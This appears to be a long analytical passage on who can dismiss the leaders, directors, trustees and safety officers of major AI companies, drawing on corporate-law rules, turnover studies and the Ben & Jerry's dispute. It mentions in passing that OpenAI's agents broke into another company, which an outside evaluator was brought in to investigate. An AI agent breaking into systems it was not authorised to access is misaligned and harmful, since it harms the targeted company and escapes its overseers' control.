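Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the attempted dismissal endangered investors and also set back the board's own mission. That describes the result fairly, but a better-prepared dismissal might have ended differently, and one case can't show how often such attempts fail.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive, which boards rarely do. Large American companies fire only about 2% of their chief executives each year, according to the economist Lucian Taylor in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). In Taylor's model, a board gradually learns from profits how able its chief executive is, and replaces them when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The model produces a rate as low as 2% only if the average board behaves as if a replacement would cost shareholders at least $200 million.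 Taylor attributes most of this apparent cost to entrenchment, meaning that directors find dismissal personally unpleasant or risky, and estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3% if that reluctance disappeared.

The size of that estimate depends on the model. If the model leaves out a good reason for keeping a chief executive, that reason will look like entrenchment. The 2% is also uncertain, because companies often present dismissals as retirements.

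In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen avoid the second problem by estimating how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, rather than sorting departures into forced and voluntary. For example, suppose 6% of chief executives leave each year at the best-performing companies, mostly because of age or choice, while 10% leave across all companies. The extra four points, or 40% of all departures, would be due to performance. Their actual estimate is between 38% and 55%. If 10% of chief executives leave each year, roughly 4% to 5.5% lose their jobs because of poor performance, at least twice as many as are counted as open dismissals.

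A typical chief executive who serves at will therefore faces a moderate risk of removal, mostly after bad financial results. Caution usually hurts those results sooner than carelessness does, so a board that reacted to performance as boards ordinarily do would be quicker to replace a cautious leader than a careless one.

### Whether job security makes chief executives more careful

*CEO Contractual Protection and Managerial Short-Termism* (Chen, Cheng, Lo and colleagues, 2015) compared companies that protected their chief executives with employment or severance agreements to companies that did not. Companies with agreements were less likely to cut research spending to avoid reporting a fall in earnings. The difference was larger where the protection lasted longer or was worth more money.

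This is the best evidence in favour of contractual protection for the leader of an AI company, because safety testing, like research spending, costs money now and pays off later, if at all. But a board that cares about the long term may be more likely both to offer such an agreement and to defend the research budget, in which case the agreement would explain only part of the spending. And most of an AI company's research makes its models more capable, so a chief executive who no longer worried about quarterly earnings might spend the money on a larger model instead of better tests.

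*CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (Peter Cziraki and Moqi Groen-Xu, 2020) examines 3,954 fixed-term contracts. Chief executives were more likely to leave as their contracts neared expiry, and performance then had more influence on whether they stayed. The same chief executive also ran a riskier company when more time remained on the contract, so bold companies hiring bold leaders can't fully explain the pattern.

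Cziraki and Groen-Xu think that chief executives with secure jobs take on long-term projects with uncertain interim results. This can benefit shareholders who want innovation, but it is more worrying in an industry where the project might be a system that nobody knows how to control. Risk in their study means fluctuations in the company's value, which can move in the opposite direction from danger to the public. For example, a six-month safety delay could make the share price more volatile while making the public safer.

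The studies suggest that job security lets chief executives act on their own long-term plans. Whether this makes an AI company safer depends on what those plans are.

### Who can remove the leaders of the main AI companies

Musk has more protection than any ordinary contract could give him. His AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and he is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman. SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board.

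According to a second amendment that SpaceX filed two days later, Musk holds 93.6% of the Class B shares, if his options count, and 84.4% of all votes. In effect, removing him requires the consent of a second body, the Class B shareholders, and he controls their vote. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reports that only Musk can remove himself while he holds most of the Class B shares.

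Other terms support this protection. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up (five on a board of eight), and can remove them with or without cause. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws let shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of its shares. The bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials in internal disputes. Because one person controls it, SpaceX doesn't have to fill most board seats with independent directors, and it doesn't plan to have an independent committee set executives' pay. SpaceX also warns investors in its prospectus that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, which gives even a director who can vote freely a reason to hesitate before removing him.

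Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is formally weaker than Musk's, but in practice he is nearly as secure. Meta's board can dismiss him as chief executive. However, he controlled roughly 60% of the shareholders' votes in 2025 and could replace any directors who tried. If they dismissed him before he replaced them, he could soon appoint a board that restored him.

Google DeepMind's leader has no comparable protection. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's leader like any other senior manager. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's chief executive answers to a board that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect because together they hold just over half the votes.

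At OpenAI, the directors of the commercial company can dismiss Sam Altman under Delaware's default rule, and the OpenAI Foundation chooses those directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects enough directors that they could dismiss Dario Amodei by themselves, unless the company's rules require a larger majority.

Anthropic's founders have a special share too, but it gives Amodei much less security than Musk has. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. New share issues can't dilute it, but it elects only the directors whom the trust does not choose. Amodei also can't use it alone, because seven founders own it through a company. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once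 that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

| Company | Leader | Who can dismiss the leader | The leader's own power over that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | Class B shareholders | Holds 93.6% of Class B shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Board | Holds enough votes to replace the board |
| Google DeepMind | Head of the division | Alphabet's management | None by vote |
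| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Influence over colleagues, but no controlling vote |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Board, with a majority elected by the trust | Part of a founders' vote that elects a minority |

Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg can all formally be removed at will, but Zuckerberg can block an attempt with his votes, and Altman overcame one with his staff's support.

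### Why an independent board should be able to dismiss at will

A chief executive who can release a dangerous model can do more harm than one who can only delay a good model, and the board may have very little time to react. The board also has to rely on the chief executive for much of what it knows. Under a for-cause rule, directors who suspected the chief executive of hiding test results would have to prove it, using records that the executive's subordinates keep. If they saw a one-in-five chance that this was happening, they would have excellent reasons to want a replacement, but they couldn't show cause.

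Sutskever worried about Altman's honesty for a long time, which shows how slowly such suspicions can develop. Taylor found that boards already dismiss chief executives less often than would be best for shareholders. Requiring cause would probably make boards even slower to dismiss them, including when a chief executive's mistakes endanger people outside the company.

The argument depends heavily on who chooses the directors. Directors who answer to investors may use the same power to remove a chief executive who delays a profitable model, and directors who are the chief executive's friends won't use it. The argument also assumes that the board can judge safety better than the chief executive, or at least with less of a stake in the answer. A board without its own technical staff may dismiss whoever alarmed it most recently because it can't judge whether the alarm was justified.

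### Protecting a chief executive who delays a release

Suppose a chief executive postpones the release of a model for six months because tests of its ability to help with biological weapons are ambiguous. The company misses its sales targets, investors elect two new directors, and the new majority replaces the chief executive with someone who will release the model. The directors can truthfully cite the missed targets as their reason, without having to argue that the tests were wrong.

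A general for-cause clause would protect this chief executive, but it would also protect one who rushed releases. A narrower clause could forbid dismissal for delaying a release on safety grounds and leave every other dismissal at will. This fits the problem better because commercial pressure almost always favours release. But the board could still cite the missed targets as its reason for dismissal, and a chief executive with poor results could announce a safety delay to become harder to dismiss. The company could address the second problem by protecting only delays that an outside evaluator had found reasonable, and only for a few months.

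A consent requirement would work better than damages, which would come too late to affect the release. For example, any dismissal within six months of a safety delay might require approval from most of the directors whom investors didn't elect. This rule would be safer in the company's charter, where a new board couldn't repeal it alone.

Investors may object that such a rule would make them pay for a chief executive's unfounded fears. The objection is partly valid, but a six-month limit would cap the cost, and investors could read the charter before buying shares. The rise in Anthropic's shares after its delay also suggests that investors don't always want the less cautious leader. However, the company had been public for only days, and its trust already chose most of the board, so this was an easy test of how investors treat caution.

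Protecting the directors from investors may do more good than protecting the chief executive from the directors. A board that doesn't need investors' votes can support a cautious chief executive and still dismiss a reckless one. A for-cause clause for the chief executive would help a cautious one stay but make a reckless one harder to dismiss.

### Founder control as a stronger form of protection

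Critics of for-cause protection for chief executives can point out that some founders already have stronger protection. The President can remove even a Federal Reserve governor for serious enough misconduct, but SpaceX's charter makes no exception for misconduct by Musk. Even if every other director concluded that he had lied about a safety test, they couldn't dismiss him without the votes of his own shares.

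Founders with this much control are free to be very careful. Musk and Zuckerberg could each delay a model for a year, and no shareholder could replace them for it. But the same votes protect them if they release a model against all advice. This should trouble anyone who wants to protect safety-minded chief executives from investors, because founder control already protects whoever holds the shares, whatever they think about safety.

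Several large investors objected to SpaceX's terms for reasons that had little to do with AI. Officials who oversee public pension funds in California and New York complained that shareholders would bear most of the economic risk but have little say (Fortune 2026). The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) urged the company to adopt a single class of voting shares, or at least to convert to one vote per share within seven years unless each class voted to extend the unequal voting. Under SpaceX's terms, the extra votes never expire and can pass to family members and trusts, so the protection they give could outlast the founder investors chose to trust.

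Founders can reply that investors accept these terms knowingly and often do well from them. Lichtenberg cites figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so control may not have caused the better returns. The returns also don't measure how people who own no shares are affected by the company's models.

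Governments can sometimes force out a company leader when shareholders can't. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of misleading investors in Tesla, his car company, and he agreed in a settlement to give up its chairmanship for at least three years, though he stayed on as chief executive. A similar power for AI safety could let a court disqualify the leader of any company developing the most advanced models if that leader deceived safety evaluators or ignored a lawful order to halt a release. Removal would require a stated ground, proof and a hearing, so it would be slower than at-will dismissal by a board, but the power would apply to Musk and Zuckerberg as well as to Altman and Amodei.

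## Removing the directors and trustees who oversee AI companies

Directors can support a cautious chief executive, or dismiss a reckless one, only while they keep their own seats. At most companies, shareholders decide which directors stay. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation decides this for every director of the commercial company, and at Anthropic, a trust decides it for most of the directors. The foundation's directors and the trustees choose their own successors, so investors in either company have little say over the people who could stop a dangerous release.

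### Delaware's rule for directors

Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation statute lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, with or without cause. The main exception is for companies with a staggered board, where directors serve two- or three-year terms and only some seats come up for election each year. Shareholders of such a company can remove a director only for cause, unless its charter allows removal without cause.

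An AI company that wanted its directors to be removable only for cause would normally have to give them staggered terms. In a 2015 case about the oil company VAALCO Energy, a Delaware judge struck down a charter provision that allowed removal only for cause, because all of the company's directors stood for election every year. Directors with this protection would also get a hearing. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a Delaware court required specific charges and a chance to answer them, and held that failing to cooperate with the company's president was not cause.

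When one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. This rule stops ordinary shareholders from voting out directors whom a foundation or trust has chosen. But it covers only removal without cause, so shareholders as a whole could arguably still remove such a director for misconduct.

Staggered terms mostly slow down investors who want to replace a board. Suppose a board of nine supports a six-month safety delay and investors want to reverse it. With annual elections, investors could replace all nine directors at the next shareholders' meeting. With a staggered board, they could replace three at that meeting and three more a year later, so they would win a majority only after the delay had ended. Staggered terms would also make it just as hard to replace a board that rushed its releases.

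### Staggered boards and company value

Economists disagree about whether this protection is good for companies. Bebchuk and Cohen, in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), found that American public companies with staggered boards had a lower market value relative to their assets. The link was strongest where the charter established the staggered board, since shareholders can't amend a charter without the directors' agreement. This fits the theory that protection from removal lets poor directors stay. But poor performance may instead lead to the protection, since companies choose their own rules and the directors of a struggling company may be the most eager to protect themselves.

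In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), Cremers, Litov and Sepe studied how companies' value changed over several decades when they adopted or dropped a staggered board. They found no evidence that staggered boards reduced value. Staggered boards were associated with higher value among companies that did a lot of research or relied heavily on the commitment of employees and customers.

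These companies still chose when to change their rules. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) largely avoids that problem by studying a 1990 law that imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated in Massachusetts. The market value, research spending and patents of these companies rose afterwards relative to other companies, mostly at the Massachusetts companies that were already innovative. This study has the strongest design of the three, but it covers only one state. Anything else that affected Massachusetts technology companies in the 1990s could also distort the result.

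AI companies look much more like the innovative companies in the later studies than like an average public company, so their investors shouldn't assume that protecting directors will cost them money. The studies are much less informative about safety because they measure value to shareholders, and a company can become more valuable by passing risks on to other people.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

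OpenAI's current structure took effect in October 2025, under a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. As long as the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, its board alone appoints the commercial company's directors. The board can also remove them, and the memorandum doesn't require any grounds for doing so. The Foundation's board can give up the shares, though it must notify the Attorney General at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control.

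The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board and not the company's, can halt a release or require safeguards without stopping it. A contract between the two organisations gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors deal with safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

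The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the commercial company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company's executives can't remove him, but the Foundation's board probably can, since boards normally choose the members of their own committees and can replace them by majority vote, and the memorandum doesn't restrict this. In November 2023 the old non-profit board removed Sam Altman as a director when it dismissed him as chief executive. Unless OpenAI's bylaws provide otherwise, a majority of the Foundation's directors could remove Kolter from the committee the day after he halted a release, without giving a reason.

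Many of those directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware's Attorney General required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors without a seat on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Two directors now fit that description: Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

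The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California's Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but not of changes to the committee's membership. A Foundation board that wanted to escape a halt could therefore replace the committee's members without giving notice. A new chair would have to come from outside the company's board, but the Foundation could meet that requirement by appointing a newcomer.

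The Foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission, so an attorney general could challenge a removal they made for commercial reasons. But a court might take months to decide, and by then the model could have millions of users.

A consent requirement would work faster. For, say, six months after a halt, the Foundation could remove a committee member only if most of the directors who don't sit on the company's board agreed. If Kolter and Christiano were the only such directors and the Foundation wanted to remove Kolter, Christiano alone would decide, so the rule would need a larger group to be credible. The full board could keep the power to overrule a particular halt if it published its reasons. That would let it correct an over-cautious committee without being able to choose a more compliant one in private.

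### Anthropic's seven directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic decided this legal form was not enough because it doesn't make directors answer to anyone who represents the public interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds directors accountable by choosing and removing them.

Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders can fill the other three seats if they agree, because their special share gives them a majority of the general shareholder vote.

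The trust can't always act alone in appointing or removing the "designated" director, who holds one of its four seats. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a TechCrunch report that if the trust names someone to this seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the company's employees. Zinner confirms that the final prospectus has an additional approval requirement for one seat. The employee vote also fits the share structure in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, which gives employees other than the founders a class of shares that votes only on a few matters.

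The designated director has more protection than the trust's other directors, whom the trust can remove at will. The trust can remove the designated director only for misconduct or with the consent of the nominating committee or the employees.

This seat could decide who controls the company. Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trust can fill three seats with people who would vote to stop it, and the founders can fill three with people who wouldn't. If the designated director sides with the founders, the trust loses four to three. It can try to replace that director, but the nominating committee can send the matter to the employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

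The employees' votes are hard to predict. Many joined because they care about safety, and they may know more about the model than the trustees do. But they also own shares that could lose value if the release is cancelled. A *Harvard Law Review* note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" and says they will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

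The TechCrunch report compares this vote to the staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Anthropic has in effect given its employees a formal version of the same power. A vote has some advantages over a mass threat to resign, since employees answer a definite question and can support the chief executive without threatening to destroy the company. But it also gives executives who are about to lose a boardroom dispute a good reason to campaign among their staff.

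An empty seat can matter as much as a removal rule. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to loops. With three directors on each side, the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the others, and the charter then in force would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The board still had one vacancy at the end of the month.

### Who can remove the trustees

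The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Terms last one year, and a trustee can serve any number of them. The trustees hold no shares in the company.

The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If that is right, the trustees may be able to notice when a chief executive is misleading the board but less able to tell whether a safety test was adequate.

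The other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, and neither the founders nor investors have a say. On average a trustee is six months from the next renewal, so one who wanted to replace the board over a risky release might not stay long enough to persuade colleagues who disagreed. Any rule on removing a trustee mid-term would normally be in the trust agreement, but loops notes that the agreement was not public.

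Bernanke has less job security as a trustee than he had at the Federal Reserve, where governors have fourteen-year terms and can be removed only for cause. A single term of five or six years would protect a dissenting trustee better than annual renewals do. It would also keep a poor trustee in place for longer, and with only five trustees, having one who stopped reading the papers would be a serious loss. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped to select the first trustees.

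The table shows who can remove the people who oversee each company.

| Office | Who can remove them | Limits on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Director of OpenAI's commercial company | Foundation board | None in the California memorandum |
| Member of OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation board, unless its bylaws differ | None in the California memorandum |
| Three of the directors the trust elects at Anthropic | The trust | None reported |
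| Anthropic's designated director | The trust | Without misconduct, needs the consent of the nominating committee or employees |
| Anthropic's other three directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | None while directors have annual terms |
| Trustee at Anthropic | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | None reported for non-renewal |

### Guardians whom investors can't remove

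Fried and Reiter make the most developed argument against this kind of structure. They call the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees "guardians". Investors normally discipline directors by threatening to replace them and by tying their pay to results. Guardians answer only to one another, and their pay can't depend on results because nobody can measure how much they have benefited humanity.

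Most critics of such arrangements expect guardians to do too little, eventually giving way because the company needs investors' money and its staff want their shares to rise in value. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A guardian who can't be removed may take a drastic step that costs investors a great deal and defeats the guardian's own purpose. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

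Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave the subsidiary's social mission and brand to an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors held seats that Unilever couldn't fill. They elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in Israeli settlements, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever had objected. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the settlements permanently, which made the settlement sales harder to stop than they had been before the board's decision.

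Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The attempt to dismiss Altman failed, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They conclude that investors should be wary of guardians unless a large majority of shareholders has a "kill switch", the power to remove them, as at Anthropic.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose guardians can override investors and whose mission is sharply at odds with profit. The two without a kill switch both had a crisis, and Anthropic, which has one, has not. Even if the switch made no difference and exactly two of the three companies were bound to have a crisis, Anthropic would still have a one in three chance of being the one that avoided it.

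The companies have also had very different amounts of time to fail. Ben & Jerry's guardians kept their conflicts with Unilever out of public view for two decades, and OpenAI's non-profit board was eight years old when it dismissed Altman. Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors only since February 2026, so we can learn little from its record so far.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their sample is small, and they don't claim that protected guardians always fail or that OpenAI would be better for society without them. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

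The details of the Ben & Jerry's case support the argument less well than its outcome does. Unilever owned the whole company, so if a supermajority of investors had been able to dismiss the independent directors, Unilever could have done so alone at any time. It could have used that power to stop the boycott in 2021, or in 2008, when the board objected to the closure of a Vermont factory and, by the board's account, Unilever agreed to keep it open. The board would have had very little power over the brand if Unilever could have dismissed any director who used it.

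Unilever's losses had other causes too. In late 2021 it made an unsuccessful £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business, and its shares fell sharply when the bid became public in January 2022. The boycott was costly, but less so than the fall in Unilever's value during the dispute suggests.

Some of the trouble came from the division of powers. The directors could decide that a product was inconsistent with the brand, but the chief executive reported to Unilever and added a line the directors had opposed to the public announcement. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the "historical social mission" the directors were supposed to protect. If so, a clearer limit on the board's powers might have prevented the crisis without making its members easier to remove. OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower task, although "safety and security" is also open to a wide range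 of interpretations.

Protection from removal didn't last. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits and ousted Mittal as chair, according to a Reuters report that Fried and Reiter cite. An AI company could also use term limits to oust a protected director unless its charter fixed the length of service as well as the grounds for removal.

OpenAI is a doubtful example of directors sacrificing profit for the mission, because the outside review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns. The directors were also much less secure in practice than they were formally. Investors had no formal power to remove them, yet most were gone within five days because the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. If investors had held that power, using it might have produced the same result more slowly.

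The argument is still useful as a warning about who could be harmed by a guardian's mistake. Unelected trustees could misread an ambiguous test, halt a harmless model and drive the best safety researchers to a less careful competitor. Fried and Reiter add that if only one or two companies have guardians, competitors will take up whatever profitable work those companies refuse. A careful trustee would want to know whether that would happen before ordering a halt, but the risk of being removed wouldn't make it any easier to find out.

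### Whether investors can still end Anthropic's trust

A kill switch can also make guardians too weak. Trustees whom investors can dismiss have a reason to avoid decisions that cost investors money, and preventing a dangerous release will sometimes be expensive. Fried and Reiter accept that Anthropic's version makes its trustees more likely to do too little. How much more likely depends mainly on how many shareholders must agree to use it.

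Anthropic's original design allowed a supermajority of shareholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority was to increase as the technology became more powerful. For years outsiders didn't know the percentage. In October 2026, loops found no such shareholder power in the company's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, and inferred that the power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

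The power appears to have survived the public offering. According to 凤凰网's summary of the TechCrunch report, the trust now continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves.

The 85% threshold is very high, because anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block the proposal. The seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, and Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. These figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders own about 10%. But Amazon, Google and the charitable fund hold about a third of the company in shares that normally have no vote. If the 85% applies only to voting shares, the founders have close to 15% and would need few or perhaps no allies to preserve the trust. If it applies to all shares, Amazon and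 Google could block the proposal together, since Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%.

The threshold could be even harder to reach if the rule counts all shares, and not just the votes cast, because every shareholder who doesn't vote would then help the trust. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so their ability to block a vote may weaken, depending on who receives the shares.

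An 85% rule gives investors little control over ordinary decisions. A six-month delay that cut the company's value by 5% would annoy many shareholders but would hardly unite 85% of them against the trust. They might reach 85% if the trustees seemed about to destroy most of the company's value. The rule therefore protects caution that costs investors money fairly well, and still offers a remedy for a disaster like the one Fried and Reiter fear, if the founders agree. But it applies equally to a trustee who destroys most of the company's value by mistake and one who gives it up to prevent a catastrophe. Large investment funds might treat the two differently, because a catastrophe would damage everything else they own.

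Critics who consider the trust weak have a better case if they focus on the designated seat, whose director has the deciding vote. Blocking the trust's choice for that seat requires only a board committee and the employees, while ending the trust requires nearly all the shareholders.

### After the founders' control ends

The founders' special share won't last indefinitely. Even if enough founders stay to keep it in force, they can choose to give it up starting ten years after the listing. KSL reports that once the share is gone, Anthropic's directors will be split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

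Public shareholders will then gain the general vote, but under section 141(k) they can remove directors early only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. If the trust still elects four directors and the shareholders elect three, an investor who wants faster releases would have to wait for the shareholders' seats to come up for election, and the directors in those seats would still be a minority.

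Staggering the board could also weaken the trust, which can now remove most of its directors at will. If the trust's directors join the staggered groups and the charter doesn't preserve that power, Delaware's default rule would limit the trust to removing them for cause. Trustees who had lost confidence in a director's judgment about AI risk might then have to wait up to three years to replace them. Anthropic can avoid this by stating in its charter that the trust may remove its directors without cause even if the board is staggered.

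## Removing safety officers inside AI companies

The directors and trustees who oversee AI companies rely on safety staff to test models, and a manager can usually dismiss those staff without consulting a director. Under California's Labor Code, a job with no fixed term is at will, meaning either side can end it, and nearly every other American state has the same default. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so most of their safety staff work at will for the managers whose releases they review.

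Google DeepMind's staff in London have somewhat more job security. British law requires an employer to have a fair reason to dismiss someone who has completed a qualifying period. But redundancy is a fair reason, and an employee who wins a claim usually gets money rather than the job back.

### What the companies publish about their senior safety officers

Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its safety policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. The version that took effect in July 2026 still has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer. Anthropic does promise to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and at least one director must be able to receive complaints about the officer.

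The chief executive can't change the policy alone, because changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the officer decides how to interpret the policy, so a new officer could change its effect without amending it.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders and its chief science officer, took on the role in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. A founder is much harder to remove than an ordinary employee because the founders share control of nearly half the board seats. Kaplan also owns a very large number of shares, so he would gain more from a successful release than almost anyone he might have to refuse.

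OpenAI has changed its head of preparedness, who leads its work on catastrophic risks, several times without announcing a dismissal. It reassigned Aleksander Madry in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 and announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI was recruiting for the job again in December 2025 and then hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Sam Altman announced the choice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

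Candela presented his move as his own decision, and Madry may have welcomed being moved. A rule against dismissal would not have covered either move. OpenAI's leadership also chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* describe how risk assessments reach internal review bodies and senior leaders. Neither restricts the removal of the people who do the assessments.

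### Dismissals, departures and closed teams

Most of the publicly known disputes since 2024 have been at OpenAI. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that a memo he sent the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the firing.

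A month later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. It also closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left to work independently. If OpenAI closed its preparedness team in July 2026, which is disputed, that closure fits the same pattern.

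In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied that her dismissal was linked to her objections. She denies the accusation.

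The largest dispute came in October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at another company. He said talking to METR was his job.

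OpenAI said the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

A former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Anthropic's best-known recent departure was a resignation. A researcher named Coxon left in September 2026 and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

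These cases don't prove that AI companies punish dissent. A company with 200 safety staff that dismisses 2% of its employees each year for ordinary reasons would dismiss about four safety staff a year. Most of them would have criticised a release at some point, because that is their job. A company can also have both an ordinary motive and a retaliatory one, for example if it enforces a confidentiality rule more strictly against critics than against everyone else.

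OpenAI might have been right about all of these employees, but outsiders have little reason to trust its account. If an independent panel had examined the evidence against the three researchers and found serious misconduct, its finding would have been far more convincing than a post on social media.

Dismissal can also cost safety staff a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In the earlier example, the official was 70% confident in a halt and would give way if the chance of dismissal rose by 10 points. If losing shares made dismissal twice as bad for the official, a 5-point rise would be enough. A company could reduce this pressure by letting a safety officer's shares keep vesting after removal.

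### What anti-retaliation law protects

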